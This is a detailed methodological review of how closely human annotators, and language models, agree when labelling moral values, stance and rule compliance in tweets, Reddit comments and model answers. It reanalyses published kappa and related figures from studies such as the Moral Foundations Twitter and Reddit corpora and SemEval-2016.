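Hoover and colleagues collected 35,108 tweets about Black Lives Matter, All Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests over Freddie Gray's death, the 2016 US presidential election, Hurricane Sandy and #MeToo, plus a set of hate speech and offensive language. Because moral language is rare even on these subjects, they used a program to score how close each tweet was to each of the ten virtues and vices. They then took about 500 of the highest-scoring tweets for each, along with about 500 that scored low.

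The annotators were 13 undergraduates at the University of Southern California, and at least three labelled each tweet. They trained together repeatedly, and in the early stages they discussed disagreements and sometimes changed a label afterwards. Hoover and colleagues asked them to be consistent but told them not to use shortcuts that would raise agreement by overriding their own judgement, which partly explains the low kappas. They thought too much pressure to agree would inflate the coefficient and hide real variation in how people read moral language.

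The table gives kappa and prevalence-adjusted kappa (PABAK) for eight combinations of label and subject. It omits the whole corpus and Hurricane Sandy because their published columns are identical, which looks like a printing error. The last column uses the two coefficients to estimate how often a second annotator had also marked the label when one annotator had marked it.

| Label | Subject | Kappa | PABAK | Second annotator also marked it |
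|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Black Lives Matter | 0.64 | 0.87 | 68% |
| Fairness | Black Lives Matter | 0.53 | 0.80 | 59% |
| Degradation | #MeToo | 0.28 | 0.52 | 43% |
| Care | Election | 0.32 | 0.80 | 37% |
| Harm | All Lives Matter | 0.20 | 0.49 | 36% |
| Purity | Baltimore | 0.23 | 0.95 | 24% |
| Betrayal | All Lives Matter | 0.06 | 0.88 | 9% |
| Authority | Hate speech | −0.10 | 0.57 | 2% |

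The estimate starts from raw agreement, which is $A_o = (1+\text{PABAK})/2$. The average rate at which annotators marked the label, $p$, then follows from $2p(1-p) = (1-A_o)/(1-\kappa)$, and the chance that a second annotator confirms a mark is $p + \kappa(1-p)$.

PABAK, a measure of agreement between annotators, is almost the same for loyalty in the Black Lives Matter tweets as for betrayal in the All Lives Matter tweets. But when one annotator marked a tweet as expressing loyalty, a second agreed about two times in three, compared with only one time in eleven for betrayal. PABAK is high in both cases because most tweets express neither loyalty nor betrayal, and it also counts agreement that a value is absent.

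A PABAK of 0.9 with a kappa of 0.1 means that two annotators match on 95% of tweets, that each applies the label to about 3% of them, and that when one applies it, the other does too only about one time in eight. That may be good enough for setting aside tweets that have nothing to do with betrayal, but it is a very weak basis for detecting betrayal. At least half of the annotators marked betrayal in only 40 of the 4,424 All Lives Matter tweets. Hoover and colleagues concluded from PABAK that agreement was "reasonably high", but this is true mainly of agreement that a label is absent.

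The negative kappa for authority in the hate-speech tweets is odder. A PABAK of 0.57 with three annotators implies that they disagreed on about 1,600 of the 4,961 tweets, but only 29 tweets were marked for authority by two or more people. So nearly all the tweets marked for authority were marked by just one of the three annotators. If all three had made that many marks at random and at the same rate, about 170 tweets would have had two or more. The most likely explanation is that one annotator saw authority in about a third of the tweets while the others hardly ever did.

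Annotators didn't always agree on whether a tweet was moral at all. For the "nonmoral" label, kappa was 0.57 in the Baltimore tweets but 0.02 in the All Lives Matter tweets, barely better than chance. The coding guide in *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024), a collection of Chinese posts, reports, however, that coders generally agreed on whether moral sentiment was present and were less consistent about which foundation was dominant.

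### When two out of four is a majority

Hoover and colleagues gave each tweet every label that at least 50% of its annotators had chosen. That takes two votes whether a tweet has three annotators or four, so with four, a tie counts as a yes.

Ties, where as many annotators were against a label as for it, were common. Among labels from an even number of annotators, 61% were ties in the election tweets, 63% in the #MeToo tweets and 70% in the Baltimore tweets. Four people labelled most of the election tweets, so more than half of the moral labels there (about 1,800 of 3,382) were ties. A rule that required a majority of annotators would remove all of these labels.

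Under the rule, a tweet's chance of getting a label also depends on how many annotators it had. Suppose 30% of readers would see loyalty in a tweet, and annotators mark it independently. The tweet would get the loyalty label 22% of the time with three annotators, 35% with four and 16% with five. Most hate-speech tweets had three annotators, most election tweets had four and most Black Lives Matter tweets had five. A program trained on the combined labels could therefore learn a lower threshold for election tweets, for reasons unrelated to their wording.

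### Five annotators chosen from 27

For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) labelled 16,123 comments from 12 Reddit communities on US politics, French politics and everyday moral questions. They used a revised version of moral foundations theory that splits fairness into equality (similar outcomes for everyone) and proportionality (rewards that match effort or merit). They also added a label for "thin" morality, meaning moral judgements that don't draw on any particular foundation, such as "John is a good man".

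Twenty-seven undergraduates trained for two months, and the five who performed best became the annotators. Performance was judged partly by how well they agreed with others and partly by their commitment to the project. At least three of the five labelled each comment.

This selection makes the coefficient harder to interpret, because it measures agreement among people who were chosen for agreeing. If 20 of the 27 reserved purity for religion and the body, while the other seven also saw it in any expression of disgust, the five who agreed best would probably all come from the 20. Their kappa for purity would be high, and the other reading would be missing from the data, even if the seven had applied it carefully and consistently. The coefficient therefore tends to overstate agreement among trained students in general, and it is a poor guide to agreement among the public. Even so, Trager and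 colleagues report that most of the kappas were low.

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, calculated PABAK for whole foundations in both corpora. Agreement by this measure was much higher on Reddit than on Twitter for loyalty (0.82 against 0.62), authority (0.78 against 0.52) and purity (0.83 against 0.58). But PABAK rises as labels become rarer, and the majority vote labelled only 2% of the Reddit comments as expressing purity and 4% as expressing loyalty. For the more common foundations, care (0.67 against 0.71) and fairness (0.64 against 0.63), the two corpora had similar scores. These figures therefore don't show that the selected Reddit annotators interpreted texts more similarly than the Twitter annotators did.

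### Moving a classifier from one corpus to the other

Trager and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model often used for classification, to predict the majority labels. They trained separate versions on Reddit and on a reduced Twitter sample, then tested each on both using F1 scores.

| Foundation | Twitter to Twitter | Reddit to Twitter | Reddit to Reddit | Twitter to Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
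| Care | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Fairness | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.58 (equality), 0.37 (proportionality) | 0.34 |
| Loyalty | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Authority | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Purity | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Every model scored lower on the corpus it wasn't trained on. On Twitter, the score for fairness fell furthest, which isn't surprising, since the two corpora define fairness differently. For the other foundations, the models trained on Reddit mostly erred by missing tweets that carried the label. The purity model, for example, was right about 56% of the tweets it flagged but found only 18% of those labeled purity.

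Trager and colleagues find these results encouraging because the models did transfer some of what they had learned. They point to differences in period and topic, and Reddit comments can also be far longer than tweets. The annotators also changed, and so did how strong a hint of purity had to be before they labeled it. Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, repeated the transfer with a newer classifier and a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive text above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. On Twitter, this probability fell from 0.90 to 0.75 for authority and from 0.90 to 0.81 for care when the training data came from Reddit. The classifier still did much better than guessing, but a shifted threshold can't fully explain the drop. Separating the effect of the annotators from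 that of the texts would require both groups of annotators to label the same posts, which neither paper did.

### Do annotators have stable habits?

*The Expression of Moral Values in the Twitter Debate*, by Stranisci, De Leonardis and colleagues, examines each annotator's habits in labeling a set of Italian tweets about immigration. Nine students and two researchers took part in the project. The annotators chose the single most relevant foundation for each tweet, or none. Agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.32 for tweets that opened an exchange and 0.17 for replies, which often depended on irony or outside knowledge. One annotator chose loyalty more than twice as often as the others did, but some of the disagreement came from the tweets themselves. The writer of one tweet complained that Italian citizens must declare their address, savings and taxes while Roma people need not. A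 reader could label this as loyalty, because it sets one group against another, or as authority, because it demands that everyone obey the law.

Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, tested whether such habits are regular enough to predict. They started with a BERT model that scores three possible answers for each foundation in a tweet (virtue, vice or absent). A simple extension gave each annotator three fixed adjustments, one per answer, so that the model could learn, for example, that an annotator rarely marks harm. A more flexible one gave each annotator separate weights for interpreting the text. The researchers then had the models predict individual annotators' labels on tweets kept out of training.

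Average F1 rose from 62.6 (out of 100) without any information about the annotator to 66.8 with the simple adjustments and 72.8 with the separate weights, gains that random slips could not have produced. The gains were largest for purity (from 56.3 to 72.9) and authority (from 57.3 to 71.3), which, along with loyalty, had the lowest agreement between annotators.

Some of the gain may come from the tweets, however. Annotators worked in clusters that had few tweets in common, so an annotator's identity is also a clue to a tweet's subject. The comparison within one cluster is more convincing, because its four members had labelled similar tweets. Two of them tended to mark nothing for either care or fairness. The other two both leaned toward marking harm on care but leaned in opposite directions on fairness. A single strictness score for each annotator would not capture this pattern.

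When Ren and colleagues replaced the learned adjustments with a simple count of how often each annotator used each label, the model did about as well. Much of what the adjustments captured was therefore probably how readily each annotator used a label. The separate weights added more, but they did not help predict the combined label. When the researchers averaged that model's predictions for all the annotators, the result was clearly worse than ordinary BERT's, partly because the model had to predict how people would label kinds of tweets they had never seen.

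Trager and colleagues used Reddit data to test whether language models could imitate individual annotators after seeing 10 to 30 examples of a person's labels. They call the results inconclusive. One possible reason is that prompting is a weaker method than training. The researchers had also picked annotators for their agreement, so those annotators may have had fewer distinctive habits to imitate.

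Other researchers have treated disagreement as something to remove. In *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022) flagged texts that annotators labelled very differently, and individual labels that fitted poorly with those on similar texts. Removing the flagged annotations improved classifiers on three moral foundations datasets. This is useful if the flagged labels were mistakes, but the method would also flag an annotator whose reading was unusual but consistent. In *Quantifying Annotator Reliability in Moral Classification of Texts*, Ren objects to majority voting because it assumes that annotators are independent and equally reliable, while in practice their reliability and bias vary with the person and the topic.

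### Do their politics matter?

Ten of the 13 Twitter annotators called themselves liberal to some degree, one was moderate and two were conservative. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 5, they averaged 3.67 for care and 3.55 for fairness, but 1.96 for authority, 1.86 for loyalty and 1.46 for purity. The Reddit annotators also leaned liberal and came from wealthier families than the average American. Stranisci and colleagues expected their Italian students to lean liberal too.

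Hoover and colleagues thought it likely that ideology would affect how people label moral values in political texts, and they collected the questionnaires so that others could check. Ren and colleagues wanted to compare the annotators' habits with their politics but could not get the data. Like Skorski and Landowska, they also count 23 annotators in the Twitter data, not 13, so the published profile may not describe everyone who labeled the tweets. Even with complete records, two conservatives would be too few to separate the effect of politics from those two people's individual habits.

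Newer projects have mostly collected information about annotators that later studies of agreement could use. *MFTCXplain* (2025), a multilingual collection of hate speech, records its annotators' ideology, religion, personality and moral values. It had only one annotator each for English, Italian and Persian, so agreement can't be measured in those languages. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), which studies public "canceling", found no statistically significant link between annotators' demographic traits and their moral foundations scores, so a team balanced by those traits could still be unbalanced in its moral values. Scores did differ by world region in *D3CODE* (2024), a study of offensive language. The annotators who endorsed all the foundations most strongly came mainly from the Indian cultural sphere, sub-Saharan Africa and Arab countries.

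None of this establishes whether a liberal and a conservative would label the same tweet differently for purity or authority. It is plausible that they would, because Epstein and colleagues found that Republicans saw some of Schwartz's values more readily.

### Language models against the annotators

Skorski and Landowska compared annotators with three language models released in 2024 and 2025: DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick. They used the Twitter and Reddit corpora and a set of news extracts labelled by 654 crowdworkers. To decide who was right, they fitted a statistical model which assumes that each text has one true label and that each annotator misses it, or sees it where it is absent, at a fixed rate. They then found the combination of true labels and error rates that best explained the labels the annotators gave, counting the language model under test as another annotator.

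By this standard, the language models usually ranked in the top quarter of annotators. On average, they missed 19% of the foundations present, while the humans missed 53%. The models also had a higher false-alarm rate, 16% against 10% for the humans. Among the tweets in the Twitter corpus where care was absent according to the estimate, Claude Sonnet 4 marked it as present in 36%, compared with 7% for the average annotator.

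A month earlier, the same two researchers, Skórski and Landowska, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Moral Gap*. They counted a foundation as present if at least one annotator had marked it, and found that language models systematically missed moral content. Both comparisons included Claude Sonnet 4, and the table shows the share of foundations missed in the Twitter corpus.

| Foundation | Average annotator, against the estimated truth | Claude Sonnet 4, against the estimated truth | Claude Sonnet 4, against any annotator's mark |
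|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 50% | 7% | 25% |
| Fairness | 44% | 9% | 32% |
| Loyalty | 47% | 20% | 68% |
| Authority | 53% | 15% | 58% |
| Purity | 59% | 8% | 65% |

Most of the change comes from the rule for deciding whether a foundation is present. When one annotator's mark is enough, the rule counts many foundations that only one person saw. On Reddit, the reported error rates imply that at least one annotator saw purity in about 10% of the comments, five times the share in which a majority did. A language model that doesn't share one person's reading is scored as missing the foundation each time. The smaller classifiers that beat the language models in that study had trained on labels made by the same rule, so they had learned its low threshold.

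The later method instead assumes there is one right answer about which foundations a text expresses. If one of three annotators marks purity and the method estimates that purity is present, the other two are counted as having missed it. Skorski and Landowska conclude that people systematically overlook moral content. But their figures would look much the same if people had different thresholds for what counts as moral and the language models had low ones.

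An independent expert reviewed posts where the language models had found much more moral content than the annotators, and agreed with the language models in most cases. In one post, the writer asked whether President Macron of France should remove "the Algerian dictator", and complained that France had done little for earlier uprisings. No annotator had marked anything moral in it, while Claude marked care, fairness and authority, each of which is plausible. But the expert reviewed only posts where the language models had found more, so the review could not catch foundations that the annotators had rightly marked and the language models had missed.

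## How far do people agree on the stance a text takes?

An annotator labelling stance knows the target in advance and usually chooses from only three answers (for, against or neither), which looks easier than picking out one of 19 values. Chance-corrected agreement in stance datasets published in 2026 runs from about 0.4 to above 0.8. This is sometimes much higher than agreement on basic human values, but the lower part of the range overlaps with the figures for those values.

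### Does the text take a side at all?

*Mawqif-XT* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) had three annotators label 996 Arabic tweets about women driving, electric cars and a three-term school year. Fleiss's kappa was 0.564 overall, 0.711 for the school year and 0.479 for each of the other two targets. Only about 13% of the tweets ended up labelled "none", but 244 of the 369 tweets without full agreement involved a choice between "none" and one of the two sides. People who labelled values had the same trouble deciding whether a text expressed a value at all, and using a short list of labels doesn't remove that problem.

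*Beyond Polarization* (2026) found lower agreement in a small check. Four graduate students labelled 40 statements as supporting, opposing or neutral toward an agenda item. All four agreed on only 15, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.397. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with partial credit for near misses, was higher at 0.558 because most disagreements were between neutral and one of the two sides.

Other teams report much closer agreement. In *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), two annotators of news about the war in Ukraine agreed on 86% of stance labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. For *A Context-Aware Dataset for Stance Detection in Bioethical Controversies on Reddit* (2026), Huang, Dai and colleagues had three crowdworkers label each of 39,600 texts. Alpha averaged 0.82 over six targets, ranging from 0.74 for mandatory vaccination to 0.96 for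 human clinical trials. The team kept the hard cases, so filtering doesn't explain the result. Seeing the post each comment was answering may have helped the annotators, but nobody labelled the comments without it for comparison. The alphas also fit poorly with the reported raw agreement rates. Given the mix of labels, 92.63% agreement on abortion should produce an alpha of about 0.88, not the reported 0.79, and 95.15% on clinical trials should produce about 0.91, not 0.96.

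Some coefficients are high partly because of what the researchers did before calculating them. The twelve annotators of *TikStance* (2026), a collection of political conversations on TikTok, had to relabel any item they disagreed on before the researchers computed alpha. *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection Enhanced by External Knowledge and Reflective Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) requires a kappa of at least 0.9 for every topic in its dataset and discards texts too simple to show a stance. Its high kappa is therefore weak evidence of how often people agree on ordinary tweets.

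### How discarding contested tweets flatters a benchmark

Researchers have been filtering stance data for at least a decade. Many of them test their programs on tweets from SemEval-2016, a competition in automatic stance detection. For *A Dataset for Detecting Stance in Tweets*, Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues paid online workers to label the tweets, with at least eight people labelling each one. Many tweets required some inference. About 65% of the tweets on legalising abortion never used the word "abortion" or the usual names for the two camps, and one tweet about Hillary Clinton called her "Monica Lewinsky's Ex-boyfriends Wife".

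*Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) reports agreement of 73.1%, defined as the share of a tweet's annotators who chose its most popular label, averaged over all tweets. This figure is often mistaken for agreement between pairs of annotators, including by Zhang. Pairwise agreement would be a good deal lower. If six of eight annotators choose "against" and two choose "favor", the most popular label has 75% of the votes, but only 16 of the 28 possible pairs agree, or 57%.

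Mohammad and colleagues then kept a tweet only if at least 60% of its annotators had chosen the same label. They discarded about 25% of the tweets according to one of their papers and about 28% according to the other. Agreement rose to 81.85% among the tweets they kept. It follows that the most popular label had only about half the votes in the discarded tweets.

Testing a program only on the remaining tweets leaves out the ones that people found hardest. If the program matched the most popular label on 80% of the kept tweets and 50% of the discarded ones, its benchmark score would be 80%, but its accuracy on all the tweets would be about 72%.

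The rule also keeps some contested tweets by luck. Suppose that for every tweet in a collection, 65% of readers would say "against" and 35% would say "favor". With eight annotators per tweet, the rule would discard the 19% of tweets that split four to four. On the rest, the winning label would have 73% of the votes on average. But 13% of the remaining tweets would be labeled "favor" only because of who happened to read them, and a ninth reader would match the published label just 61% of the time. Real tweets vary in difficulty, which makes the effect smaller, but 81.85% is still too high as an estimate of how often a new reader would agree.

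Mohammad and colleagues also filtered the annotators. They labelled a small set of check questions themselves and discarded all the work of anyone who matched fewer than 70% of their answers. This removes careless workers, but it may also remove careful ones who read the tweets differently from the researchers.

*DEBAGREEMENT* (Pougué-Biyong, Semenova and colleagues, 2021) used a similar rule for Reddit replies, which annotators labelled as agreeing with the comment above, disagreeing with it or neutral. Annotators were unanimous on only 33% of the comment-reply pairs. The researchers dropped 13% of the pairs because the final label was "unsure" or fewer than two-thirds of the annotators agreed.

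According to Zhang, the best scores on the SemEval tweets have risen from below 60 to above 80. This shows progress on tweets whose stance most people can see, but it is weaker evidence of progress on tweets whose stance is less clear, which a program will still have to classify when it is used on ordinary posts.

### One overall label or several separate judgements

Under the SemEval instructions, annotators were to choose "neutral" for a writer who partly supports the target and partly opposes it. Fewer than 1% of tweets got that label, and Mohammad and colleagues merged it with "no clue". Zhang suspects that many of the discarded tweets expressed mixed opinions.

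In Zhang's carbon-tax sentence, the writer accepts the science but opposes the main policy, so annotators who agree on each point can still disagree on the overall label if they weight the points differently. When three annotators split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees. The points in the tweet "Fix poverty first. Climate can wait." all support the same label, so annotators will choose "against" however they weight them.

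To test the idea, Zhang had three graduate students label 300 texts from published datasets, 60 on each of five targets. For each text, the students labeled the overall stance and the stance on each of three dimensions of the target, or "not applicable" if the text didn't address that dimension. A language model had proposed the dimensions from the texts, and the researchers settled the final list. For school closures, the dimensions were health and safety, equity and access, and criticism of government policy.

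Agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1, was higher on each of the 15 dimensions than on the overall label for the same target. The gap was widest for school closures and narrowest for Joe Biden. Zhang concludes that annotators mostly see the same things in a text, and that disagreement arises when they have to reduce those things to one label.

Zhang also published the raw agreement. The last two columns of the table give estimates of Fleiss's kappa, calculated from the raw agreement and AC1.

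| Target | Overall label, AC1 | Dimensions, mean AC1 | Overall label, kappa | Dimensions, mean kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School closures | 0.214 | 0.707 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Climate change | 0.559 | 0.845 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Anthony Fauci | 0.584 | 0.799 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Abortion | 0.811 | 0.917 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Joe Biden | 0.870 | 0.952 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Measured by kappa, agreement is still higher on the dimensions than on the overall label for school closures and for Fauci, the US government's best-known adviser on COVID-19. It is no longer higher for climate change and Biden, and for abortion it is much higher on the overall label. The estimates are approximate, but the difference for abortion is too large to be due to rounding.

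AC1 and kappa diverge because most answers on a single dimension were often the same. For the effect of climate change on biodiversity, roughly 94% of the judgements appear to have agreed on the stance. This imbalance raises AC1 and lowers kappa, as it does when a value is rare, and it leaves few opposing cases to test whether annotators can tell support from opposition.

The "not applicable" option is a bigger problem for the comparison. Zhang calculated agreement on a dimension only from the annotators who thought the text addressed it. If one annotator saw a point about equity and another saw none, their disagreement wasn't counted, just as the ValuesML figures left out passages that only one expert highlighted. For the overall label on climate change, abortion and Biden, annotators had to answer "favor" or "against" even when a text gave little sign of either. Unclear texts therefore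 lowered agreement on the overall label but could leave agreement on the dimensions unchanged. Zhang could check this with the existing labels by recalculating agreement on the overall label from only the texts and annotators that count toward each dimension.

The study's dimensions would not have fully captured the carbon-tax sentence. For climate change, they were biodiversity, government policy, and public awareness and activism. Annotators could have recorded the sentence's opposition to the tax, but they would have had no obvious place to record whether the writer accepts the science.

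Zhang reports that 15 out of 15 is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001), but that calculation treats the 15 comparisons as independent. They aren't, because three dimensions share each overall label and the same three people made all the judgements. Counting each target once gives five out of five, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. The school-closures result is still the most persuasive, because raw agreement rose from 0.47 to 0.78 and both coefficients also rose. It is unknown how much of that rise would remain if "not applicable" were treated fairly.

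### When a sentence leaves the position out

Annotators can also disagree because they have to fill in something the text doesn't say. In *Whose truth is it anyway?*, van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's politics affect how they fill in what is missing. They ran an experiment in the Netherlands in 2022, after preregistering their hypotheses and analysis plan, and repeated it in the United States in 2023, with about 2,000 participants each time.

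Participants read short sentences about what a party says on four issues and marked the party's position as "in favor", "against", "no stance" or "don't know". The sentences varied in their wording and in whether they named the party or just called it "X". In the American version, for example, some people read that Democrats say "we need to put a tax on carbon emissions", while others read that they say "carbon emissions policy should be implemented differently". The second sentence is underspecified because it calls for a change without giving a direction.

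The wording mattered most. When a sentence stated a position, participants almost always identified it. If they could see the party's name, about 85% also inferred a position from sentences that didn't state one, usually that the party was against something.

Participants' ideology had very little effect on whether they gave the expected answer. Van der Velden and colleagues measured how far each participant stood from the party on a left–right scale from 0 to 10, and the effect of this distance was negligible in both countries. The Dutch coefficient was borderline significant, but at 0.002 it would amount to only about two percentage points between people at opposite ends of the scale. Three other measures of ideology, including whether participants had voted for the party, showed no bias either.

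Political distance mattered somewhat more for underspecified sentences, but the results are hard to interpret. The Dutch difference was about ten percentage points when only "no stance" counted as correct. The American difference was about five points and appeared only under a more lenient standard, added after preregistration, that also accepted some inferred positions. The paper describes the direction of the Dutch effect in two incompatible ways. Politically distant participants were more likely to read a position into an underspecified sentence in the Netherlands, and less likely to in the United States, when the researchers applied the lenient standard.

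The evidence on political knowledge is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Van der Velden and colleagues conclude that knowledge had a clear effect on how people read underspecified sentences, but in their results, it did not significantly change how often people inferred a position from these sentences. Descriptively, better-informed people gave the expected answer more often in the Netherlands and less often in the United States.

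Hiding the party's name reduced the effect of underspecified wording, which cut the chance of a correct answer by 45 percentage points when people saw the name and by 30 points when they saw "X". But hiding the name lowered the share who inferred a position only from 85% to 80%, and on immigration it made people more likely to infer one. These comparisons were exploratory. The preregistered question was whether hiding the name would weaken the influence of ideology and knowledge. It did not change the influence of ideology in either country, perhaps because that influence was already so small, and it changed the influence of knowledge only in the Netherlands under the lenient standard.

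This doesn't rule out political bias in labelling generally. The experiment used four issues, a few short sentences and two samples of volunteers. Epstein and colleagues found links between people's own values and the values they saw in posts, which leave more to interpret than a party's position on a tax. Van der Velden and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer in which coders were more likely to report a pro-immigration position when the same sentence was labelled as coming from a left-wing party.

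An agreement coefficient would not show most of what van der Velden and colleagues found. If 85% of annotators infer a position from a sentence that states none, they may agree closely with one another while breaking an instruction to label only stated positions. Whether they are wrong depends on what the labels are for. Van der Velden and colleagues suggest training annotators to use a fixed definition when a study compares what newspapers wrote, but not when it measures what readers understood.

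### Political leaning and evaluative language

Agreement is lower still when annotators have no specific target. In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked crowdworkers whether each of 1,000 arguments from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* was political. Three people judged each argument, and alpha was 0.305. Alpha was 0.317 for arguments where a group of language models was more confident about the answer and 0.259 where it was less confident. The difference is small, so the models' confidence was a poor guide to which arguments people would find easy.

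Robinson and colleagues then chose 100 arguments that all three people had called political, and showed them to crowdworkers in pairs. Some workers had to say which argument was more left-wing, others which was more right-wing, and both groups could answer "equal". The rankings from the two groups agreed very closely, with an alpha of 0.889. Robinson and colleagues take this as evidence that people are better at comparing arguments than at judging them one by one.

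But 0.889 measures agreement between two rankings, each built from some 2,800 answers, while 0.305 measures agreement between individuals. Individuals did not agree closely on the comparisons either. When asked which argument was more left-wing, all three people gave the same answer for 28% of the pairs, and each gave a different answer for 15%. If they had chosen among the three answers at random, those figures would have been 11% and 22%. Chance-corrected agreement was only about 0.2, assuming people used the three answers equally often. About a third of the pairs were hard by design, because the models had given both arguments similar scores. Combining many comparisons evidently cancels out a lot of individual disagreement, so a ranking can be reliable even when the individual judgements behind it are not very reliable.

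In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) studied evaluative language, the words speakers use to express feelings and opinions. Pairs of linguistics students labelled every sentence in 22 TED talks from 11 fields. They first decided whether a sentence was evaluative, then whether it expressed an emotion, a judgement of a person's behaviour or character, or an assessment of a thing. Agreement on the first question was moderate in some fields (Cohen's kappa was above 0.50 for education and politics) and much lower in history and psychology.

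Agreement on the type of evaluation was worse. Alpha for judgements of people ranged from −0.04 to 0.42 across the fields. For the other two types, the ranges were −0.02 to 0.45 and −0.02 to 0.54, though the paper's caption gives both the same name. One speaker said in a talk, "I think it's been a weird 100 years." One student labelled this as an assessment of a thing, since it describes the years. The other labelled it as a judgement of behaviour, presumably because people had made the years weird.

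Each field had its own pair of students, so a low score may reflect the talks, the students' English or how tired they were. These ranges therefore don't show that some fields are harder to label than others. The students also never discussed their disagreements in pairs. Doing so might have helped them catch simple slips, such as when one student labelled a sentence about getting "really badly lost" as "non-evaluative".

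Imamovic and colleagues also had a senior linguist label 40 sentences from each field. The two students had agreed with each other particularly well on which entertainment sentences were evaluative, but their agreement with the linguist in that field was among the lowest.

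## How far do people and models agree on whether an answer complies with a stated value?

Two people checking whether answers followed a plain request reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.93. Three crowdworkers checking answers against statements from OpenAI's published rules for its models had pairwise kappas of 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02, which is close to random. Agreement on compliance can evidently be very high or almost absent, and a verifier for values has to apply principles closer to OpenAI's rules than to a plain request.

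### Why compliance is a different question

A verifier receives an answer and a stated value, so it doesn't have to pick a value from a list, a choice on which the ValuesML experts often disagreed. The developer can also write down criteria, add examples of good and bad answers, and decide known hard cases in advance.

A stated principle, however, may not apply to the question at all. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) separates two ways models can disagree when they label a pair of answers. They can disagree about whether a principle applies and about which answer it favours. Principles can also conflict, and most can be met to varying degrees, so somebody has to decide how much is enough.

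Suppose the principle is "respect the user's autonomy", and a user asks whether to turn down a job abroad to look after their father. The reply recommends turning it down, explains why, and adds that the choice is the user's. Two readers could agree that this reply expresses benevolence but disagree on whether it complies with the principle. One might think that telling the user the choice is theirs is enough, while the other thinks any firm recommendation on such a personal matter puts too much pressure on the user.

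Advice can also comply with a value that it barely expresses, as the accurate reply about bus times did with honesty. ValueJudge, the automatic labeller in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, identifies Schwartz's values in advice and records whether the advice favours acting on each one. Its instructions include an example of advice to reflect on your own aspirations and weigh them against other people's expectations. The example is labelled "neutral" on self-direction because the advice favours neither side. Someone checking whether the same advice respects autonomy might rate it close to ideal.

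Agreement figures for value expression therefore can't be used to estimate agreement on compliance, or the reverse. Kappa also depends on how often each label occurs, and the rates differ between the two tasks. Most values are absent from most texts, while most answers from a well-trained model comply with most rules.

### What the 0.81 for ValueJudge measured

In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, two annotators labelled GPT-4o's advice on dilemmas, the same task that ValueJudge performs. For each of ten values, they marked whether the text expressed it and, if so, whether the advice favoured acting on it. The paper reports their agreement on whether a value was present as a kappa of 0.81 in an appendix and 0.75 in the main text. Neither figure measures agreement on compliance, because the annotators had no stated value to check the advice against.

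Several features of the study probably raised agreement. The definitions are narrow and list what not to count. Benevolence, for example, requires advice that clearly puts a specific close person's welfare first, and general kindness isn't enough. ValueJudge's prompt also includes an instruction to leave a value out when uncertain. If the annotators followed the same rule, many doubtful cases would have counted as agreement that the value was absent. The texts were also probably clearer than most, since GPT-4o was given the value definitions when it wrote the texts.

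Some of the ten values also appear far more often than others. By ValueJudge's count, security appears in about 62% of the replies that GPT-4o wrote after reasoning, and hedonism in about 3%. If the kappa pools all ten values, two people who assigned each value at random, but at its own rate, would score about 0.21 instead of 0. Correcting for this would lower the kappa only from 0.81 to about 0.76, so pooling explains little of the result.

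Two annotators' labels don't show whether a third would have agreed. The ValuesML teams differed widely under a single guide, so agreement within one pair is weak evidence of how well another pair would agree. The two may also share a habit that most readers lack, and when they disagree there is no majority. ValueJudge agreed less closely with labels that two annotators had settled on together, with a kappa of 0.62.

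The same paper includes a judgement closer to compliance. GPT-4o rewrote dilemmas so that each reflected a particular value, and two annotators judged whether 202 of the rewrites were emotionally and morally appropriate to their values. Their kappa was 0.53. The gap from 0.81 has more than one possible cause, because both the texts and the question were different.

### People judging answers against written rules

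Agreement is highest when a rule leaves little to interpret. For *CompOrca* (2026), which labels whether the answers in a training dataset do what was asked, two people judged 150 answers and agreed on all but five. Many of the requests couldn't be answered, but the codebook already had a rule for this hard case. A reply pointing out the problem counted as compliant only if the request had listed that as a permitted answer.

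*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, also asked annotators a narrow question, whether an answer committed one named violation. Six people judged 90 answers, two people per answer, and the pairs agreed on 80, for a kappa of 0.76. With that level of agreement, kappa could be this high only if neither label was rare, so prevalence wasn't pulling it down. With only 90 answers, the 95% interval is roughly 0.62 to 0.90. A model judge agreed with the people almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.71).

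Agreement falls when people have to judge degree. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students rated 100 model answers on a scale from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). They gave the same score to 56% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.43, but were within one point of each other on 95%, so they mostly disagreed about strength. A verifier that outputs only yes or no needs a cutoff on such a scale, and two ratings one point apart become a complete disagreement if they fall on opposite sides of it.

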